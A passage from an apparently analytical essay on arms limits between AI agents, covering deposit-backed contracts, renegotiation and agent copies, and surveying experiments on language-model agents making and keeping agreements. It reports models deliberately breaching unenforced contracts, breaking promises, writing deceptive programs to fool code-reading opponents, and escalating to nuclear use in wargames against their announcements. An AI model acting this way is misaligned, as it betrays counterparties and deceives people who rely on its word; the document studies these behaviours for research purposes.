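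### Fighting in the laboratory

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports an experiment in which 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, behaved much as this theory predicts. The researchers paired the students anonymously and gave each pair a prize of 100 points per round. Each student spent 30 points on arms and then chose to "split" or "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. If both chose to split, each got half the prize, for a net gain of 20 points. If either chose to flip, the prize shrank by 30 points and the computer picked a winner at random to receive the remaining 70. After the spending on arms, the winner gained 40 points and the loser lost 30.

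The computer then decided by chance whether there would be another round, but the students didn't choose again. In every later round, students who had split netted 20 points each, while the winner of a fight got the full 100 points and the loser got nothing. A pair that fights therefore loses 30 points once, while a pair that settles spends 60 points on arms in every later round. Fighting has the higher expected payoff if the chance of another round is above one third.

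| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

McBride and Skaperdas chose the same three probabilities that Dal Bó had used in his prisoner's dilemma experiment. A longer future had made people cooperate more in that experiment, but it made them fight more in this one. The large increase in fighting came between 0 and 50 per cent, and the small difference between 50 and 75 per cent was not statistically significant overall. About half the pairs fought even when there was no future to win, since it takes only one person to start a fight.

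Only 39 of the 72 students followed the theory, choosing to fight more often at both of the higher probabilities than when there was no chance of another round. Afterwards, 52 students could explain why a longer future made fighting more attractive, and two thirds of them had followed the theory, compared with a fifth of the rest. Agents that calculate their expected payoffs reliably might follow it more closely than these students did, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

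The experiment also had no contracts. If a contract had removed the arms fee from every round after the first, settling would have been worth 70 points at the middle probability and 170 at the highest, compared with 55 and 155 for fighting, so fighting would no longer have been the better choice. For that to be true at the highest probability, the contract would have needed at least an 83 per cent chance of holding for the whole match. Nobody has tested whether people would trust such a contract enough to stop fighting, but adding one to the design would be simple.

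Other laboratory work supports parts of this account. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley used a game without arming costs in which bargaining strength changed over time, and found that people reached less efficient outcomes when further rounds were more likely. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's design, argues that cooperation is more likely if heavier arms make a fight more destructive. If so, an arms limit makes fighting more attractive to agents who expect to have to arm again later, because it makes a fight less destructive.

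### Amendment and expiry

If only a lasting contract removes the motive for war, A and B might want one that nobody can ever change. But then they couldn't adapt it to new circumstances. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* criticises enthusiasts for neglecting this problem, since parties who can't plan for everything need an efficient way to adjust their agreement over time.

An unchangeable contract prevents agents from raising a limit or extending it to another weapon when circumstances change. Suppose A and B agree on a limit of 12.5 for the cheap weapon, and a year later the expensive weapon's cost falls from four times that of the cheap one to twice. Each agent now adds 12.5 units of strength at a cost of 25, so it spends 37.5 in all and nets 62.5. If they raised the limit on the cheap weapon to 25, neither would buy the expensive one, and each would net 75. If they could monitor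 the expensive weapon too, they could include it in the old limit, and each would net 87.5 again.

Free renegotiation would weaken the penalties, however. Suppose the limit is 12.5, the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and the code destroys a cheat's deposit of 50. A would gain 25 by cheating, so its expected loss of 25 is just enough to deter it. But suppose A and B can amend the contract at any time if both agree. If the monitor catches A, both agents would rather divide the deposit than let the code destroy it. If they take 25 each, A's expected loss from cheating is only 12.5, so A cheats.

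Holden and Malani argue that a blockchain can either make the original contract impossible to renegotiate or hold the parties to a renegotiation procedure they chose in advance. The second option seems better for A and B. They could allow changes to future limits but not to penalties for earlier conduct, and delay each change until the monitor has checked the period before it. They could still make private deals outside the contract, but the code can be written not to execute them.

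The old contract also affects the terms of the new one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party may have to be paid to give up terms that no longer suit the other side. When the expensive weapon gets cheaper, A could refuse to raise the limit unless B paid it most of their joint gain of 25 units. B would still get at least the 62.5 it nets under the old contract. Without that contract, B's fallback in bargaining would be the 50 it gets under anarchy.

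Requiring both agents to consent to amendments fails when a gap in the contract benefits only one of them. Suppose A alone discovers an unlisted weapon that takes the same resources to build as the listed one. A can arm with 37.5 units of strength without breaking the contract and net 112.5, while B nets only 37.5, so A has no reason to agree to an amendment. An expiry date would give B some leverage, because B could refuse to renew. Both would then net 50 again, which is better for B and much worse for A. A should then prefer to list its new weapon, which would give each agent 87.5.

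But an expiry date also brings back the fear of future arming. If the agents think there is only an even chance of renewal, the two-period calculation applies, and they prefer war whenever more than 89 per cent of the prize would survive. They may also start to arm before the contract ends, because neither wants to be unarmed when it does. Automatic renewal, with a long notice period before either side can leave, reduces this problem. B can still threaten to leave if A exploits a gap, and the limits and deposits stay in place while they negotiate. The notice period has to be long enough for negotiation but short enough that A can't win everything through the gap before it ends. If one victory could eliminate B, there may be no notice period short enough, and B would need an arbiter who can act immediately.

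### Copies, successors and owners

An owner can escape a contract that limits each agent by changing an agent or starting new ones, which takes only minutes. Suppose the limit is 12.5 units of arms per agent, and A's owner starts two more agents with 12.5 units each. The three agents together hold 37.5 units, the amount A would choose if it cheated on the limit. The owner nets 112.5 without breaking any rule. If B's owner responds in the same way, each side ends up with four agents and 50 units, as if there were no contract.

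The limit therefore has to cover everything that acts for A's owner. This again raises the difficulty of finding undeclared machines, and it is also hard to decide who acts for whom. A freelance agent that expects a share of A's winnings may have no written agreement with A. An arbiter could judge such cases from payments and behaviour, but A can delay the payments until the contract has ended.

A contract that identifies A by a fingerprint of its program stops applying when the owner updates the program. Treating every update as a breach would stop the owner from fixing security flaws. The agents can avoid both problems by attaching the obligations to the deposit and to the right to a share of the prize. Whichever program controls A's account then has the same money to lose, and anyone who buys A's share also takes on A's limit on arming.

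A deposit deters A from breaking the limit only if the people who control A would lose the money by doing so. If A's owner is nearly bankrupt and has promised any refund to creditors, the owner gets nothing back by keeping the limit, so the locked deposit is no deterrent. B could ask for proof that nobody else has a claim on the deposit, but a private promise wouldn't appear on a ledger. The deposit is also a weak deterrent if A's owner plans to close the business soon and keep whatever A can seize before then.

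B could also try to bind A's owner by law. Ciliberto and colleagues note that AI agents are not generally legal persons who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind them may be liable. They add that even an agent with legal obligations might have no reason to care about breaking them. An ordinary contract between the owners could cover copies, successors and hired helpers in a few words, and a judge could interpret those words if something unexpected happened. If the owners share a reliable court, it would make sense for them to sign such a contract and use code for quick penalties. If A's owner is anonymous or out of reach, B has only the deposit and the arbiter to rely on, and should keep enough arms to survive if either fails.

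## Do language-model agents make and keep binding agreements?

The deposits and limits above assume that A and B calculate their own interests correctly. Agents built on language models may not, so it matters how they respond to contracts. Several recent experiments have tested this with trade and simple games.

### Cooperation with and without a mechanism

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *CoopEval*, testing six models from 2024 and 2025 in four games where each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if everyone cooperates. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the unmodified games, five of the models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

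The researchers then added four mechanisms that might support cooperation. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember the last few rounds. With reputation, each player meets new partners and sees their records. The other two, contracts and mediation, are closer to what A and B need.

A contract is a set of payments between the players that depend on what they do. Each agent proposes one, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. In the prisoner's dilemma that the models played, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its victim 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the victim with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

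A mediator is a program that acts for any player who delegates to it. The agents propose and vote on mediators in the same way. A good mediator cooperates on behalf of all the players if they all delegate to it, and otherwise defects on behalf of those who did. It works much like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, except that a third party runs the mediator.

The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The percentages do not measure how often the models cooperated.

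| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, full history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

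Most of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game, which has three players instead of two. Mediation did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models, often failed to delegate when they should have. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others. Contracts, mediation and repetition then each achieved at least 99 per cent of the possible gain, but the figure fell to 2 per cent with no mechanism. These mechanisms therefore seem to work better with stronger players.

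This is encouraging for A and B, but the games leave out the hardest part of an arms agreement, which is stopping agents from hiding a defection or failing to pay. In the games, the software prevented both by recording every action and collecting every payment.

### Writing the contract

The models were fairly good at drafting contracts for these games. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did, as did 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game, where the players have different roles, was harder, and for most models only 50 to 67 per cent of proposals achieved this. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good draft was often enough for the whole group.

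The gains were not always evenly shared. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent of the payoff gain from full cooperation, so it did better than it would have if everyone had cooperated. GPT-4o averaged 45 per cent.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* used a richer game in which the agents had to bargain in conversation. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each starts with plenty of chips in its own colour but none in the other's. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, and every chip left over earns 5 more. Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can also break these promises. Before the game starts, they may negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

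- A coded trading contract lists the squares that each player will pay for, and software transfers the chips automatically. A player that can't pay when the time comes scores zero.
- A natural-language trading contract consists of the negotiation itself. A separate language model rereads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- A coded points contract transfers some of a player's finishing points to the other player.

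Six models each played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Coded trading contracts raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players finished in 79 per cent of games with a coded trading contract, 61 per cent with no contract, and 46 per cent with a natural-language contract.

Both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four from each other on these boards, so they usually had to make further deals. Players with natural-language contracts made only half as many further deals as players with the other kind, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. If A and B made the same mistake, signing an arms limit could lead B to stop watching for weapons that the limit left out.

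On boards where Red could cross alone and Blue couldn't, coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and didn't significantly change Red's. Points contracts were often lopsided, and on 39 per cent of these boards only one player received any points from the other. Red did especially well from take-it-or-leave-it offers. These results come mostly from a single run per board. Each model played only against copies of itself, so the results can't show how a strong model would treat a weaker one.

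Newer models also make bad deals when the future is uncertain. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate 11-week catering contracts. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in about 15 per cent of the contracts at least one side was not expected to benefit. In one setting with very uncertain prices and deliveries, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that on average benefited both sides. The models rarely added clauses to cover things going wrong unless the researchers told them to. An arms contract needs many such clauses, for example to cover a monitor that stops reporting.

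### Keeping the contract

Without enforcement, the models' promises are unreliable. When there was no contract, agents in the board game broke 32 per cent of their promises to pay for a move. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, though some players failed to pay only because they had run out of chips.

Sajja and colleagues studied this more directly, with contracts that nobody enforced. To separate keeping a contract from negotiating one, they gave the models ready-made contracts and a partner program that complied until the model broke the contract. The models did so in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest when GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer. In that role, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, and earned about 6 per cent more than a customer that kept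 the contract.

A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches and 56 per cent of suppliers' as deliberate. Making the contracts easier to keep didn't reduce the number of breaches. Their timing also fits the earlier analysis of instalments, in which the threat of losing later payments no longer deters breaches once no payments remain.

Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 3 and 13 per cent but also reduced their earnings. A could not rely on B having such instructions, because B's owner writes them and may profit from leaving them out. Attestation could prove which instructions B had received, but A would still face the remaining risk that B breaks the contract.

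No agent in this experiment lost a deposit for cheating, so the experiment doesn't show that deposits would fail. Agents that break promises for a gain of 6 per cent seem likely to respond to a penalty larger than that gain. The agents also protected themselves well, nearly always stopping cooperation when the other side broke the contract first.

### Saboteurs in a market

Penalties did less well in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each could make only one good and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. Programs that always cheated joined the market in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 participants.

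The agents could talk to each other in every version of the market. In one version, they could also sign contracts with a fixed penalty of six units for a breach, twice the value of one traded item. In another, they could hand a trade to a mediator, and if both sides did so, neither could cheat. The table gives the honest agents' average gains.

| Rounds | Saboteurs | Talk only | Contracts | Mediation |
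|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 318 | 271 | 359 |
| 51–100 | 4 | 310 | 287 | 388 |
| 101–150 | 8 | 298 | 285 | 402 |
| 151–200 | 16 | 283 | 287 | 407 |
| All | | 1,209 | 1,130 | 1,556 |

Contracts did worse than talk alone even before the first saboteur arrived. Signing one took several steps, many agents saw the penalty as a risk, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents breached 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due, though saboteurs may have committed many of these breaches. By the last 50 rounds, when almost half the participants were saboteurs, contracts were doing as well as talk alone.

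The market result probably differs from *CoopEval*'s because the market agents already cooperated more without contracts. They could trade profitably on trust and had little to gain from a contract, whereas most models in *CoopEval* defected unless something stopped them. The ratio-form arms contest is more like *CoopEval*, because neither agent has a reason to stay unarmed without an agreement.

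Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs in the mediated market with language models and tried six sets of instructions for them. The most harmful attack combined bait offers with messages that mentioned real trades and added claims nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. It reduced the honest agents' gains by 13 per cent. But the first set of instructions had raised their gains by 14 per cent, and Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so chance could explain much of either figure.

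The mediator in this market was also free, neutral and impossible to attack, whereas A and B would have to pay for a mediator and defend it.

### Reading each other's code

A language model might judge what another program will do without finding a proof or an exact copy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when they hid revealing names and comments, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

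This original calculation applies that accuracy to the arms contest. Suppose A reads B's program, stays unarmed if it predicts that B will too, and otherwise holds 50 units, and that A is wrong 12 per cent of the time, whether B is peaceful or armed. A peaceful B nets 100 when A reads it correctly and nothing when A misreads it, for an average of 88. If B arms with 50, it nets 150 when A misreads it and 50 otherwise, for an average of 62. So even imperfect reading could deter B from arming.

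This assumes that B can't choose a program that A is likely to misread. The 239 programs came from a public library and weren't written to fool a language model. But B's owner could test thousands of armed programs on a copy of A and submit one that A took to be peaceful.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied deception in a second experiment, where agents running on the model Kimi K2 repeatedly wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive tried more tricks but didn't score much better than their opponents. In simulations where successful types of agent spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced the other types.

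The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round. Later programs relied more on the opponent's past actions, which wouldn't help A and B if they meet only once. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had language models revise their programs in response to another agent's code, but tested the method on coordination and cooperative foraging, where the agents have little reason to deceive.

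Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether code written by language models could pass machine-checked safety proofs. In a related task, language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean that Duclaux and colleagues used to check their theorems about programs that read each other, and the work took about two months. Those programs are short and written in a small, specially designed language, so proving as much about the software that controls an agent's accounts would be harder.

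### Crises without contracts

The most alarming evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 matches. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

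No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly. The models did sometimes reduce their level of violence, but the mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude.

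The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude reliably did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match that had no deadline, but it escalated sharply when there was a deadline and won six of those eight matches. This fits the worry that agents will arm as a contract nears its end. Payne cautions that the matches with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

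The set-up differs from a contract on arms. The models could announce restraint but could not bind themselves to it. They moved at the same time, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident. Every match also had a winner, whereas A and B can both do well by disarming. Payne's results are therefore best compared with *CoopEval*'s games without a mechanism. The results suggest that models won't disarm by themselves, but not that models would refuse or break an enforceable limit.

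*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced between states that relied on language models, because nobody can verify whether a model will escalate a conflict. It cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly.

This is a strong objection to any agreement that depends on trusting the other side's model. A deposit depends on detecting arms, which doesn't require predicting what the model will do. But it works only if the prospect of losing money changes the model's behavior, so it would not deter an agent that escalates regardless of the loss.

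### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment in which language-model agents could make binding contracts on arms. The closest was *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), in which models give one-off advice, such as whether Russia should join a treaty banning nuclear tests, and have no other agent to bargain with. Tewolde and colleagues name disarmament as a natural extension of their work.

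A small experiment based on A and B could start to fill the gap:

1. Two language-model agents each receive 300 units and an instruction to finish with as many as possible. The rules explain the 200-unit prize and the ratio form with m = 1.
2. In every version except the first, the agents exchange up to eight messages.
3. In the versions with a contract, software offers them a limit of 12.5 units of arms each and a fixed deposit. The contract takes effect only if both accept.
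4. Each agent buys arms without seeing the other's choice.
5. The software divides the prize in proportion to arms, or equally if neither agent has any. It has a 50 per cent chance of detecting each breach, and destroys the deposit of any agent it catches.

The table shows what agents that maximise their expected units should do.

| Version | Arms of each | Each nets |
|---|---|---|
| No messages and no contract | 50 | 50 |
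| Messages only | 50 | 50 |
| Contract with a deposit of 60 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Contract with a deposit of 20, if both accept | 50 | 40 |

With a deposit of 60, an agent that exceeds the limit loses 30 units on average and can gain at most about 29, whatever the other agent holds. With a deposit of 20, it loses 10 on average and gains 25 if the other agent complies. Both agents should therefore cheat when the deposit is 20. That would leave them worse off than with no contract, so they should refuse to sign.

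Comparing the two deposits is the most important part of the test. If agents keep the limit with a deposit of 60 but refuse or break the contract with a deposit of 20, they are responding to the penalty as the theory assumes. If they keep the limit with either deposit, something other than the penalty is restraining them, perhaps a habit of keeping promises, and A couldn't count on every rival having it. If they often break the limit even with a deposit of 60, the deposits calculated for A and B are too small for agents of this kind.

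Another version could let the agents write the contract themselves. A deposit of 60 would be far too small to enforce a complete ban, even though a ban sounds safer than a limit of 12.5 units. This version would show whether language models notice before signing that the deposit is too small.

Three models make six pairings, including each model with itself. Thirty short matches for each pairing in each of the four basic versions would total 720. The researchers should vary the size of the prize, and scale the limit and deposits with it, so that the models can't just recall a textbook answer.

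They should also run the experiment twice, once in military terms and once in neutral words such as McBride and Skaperdas's "split" and "flip". Sajja and colleagues found similar behaviour when they changed the business from catering to hotel cleaning or AI hosting, but none of these settings resembles a war. If the models kept to the limit when the rules used neutral words but broke it when the rules mentioned weapons, the military setting might explain part of what Payne observed.
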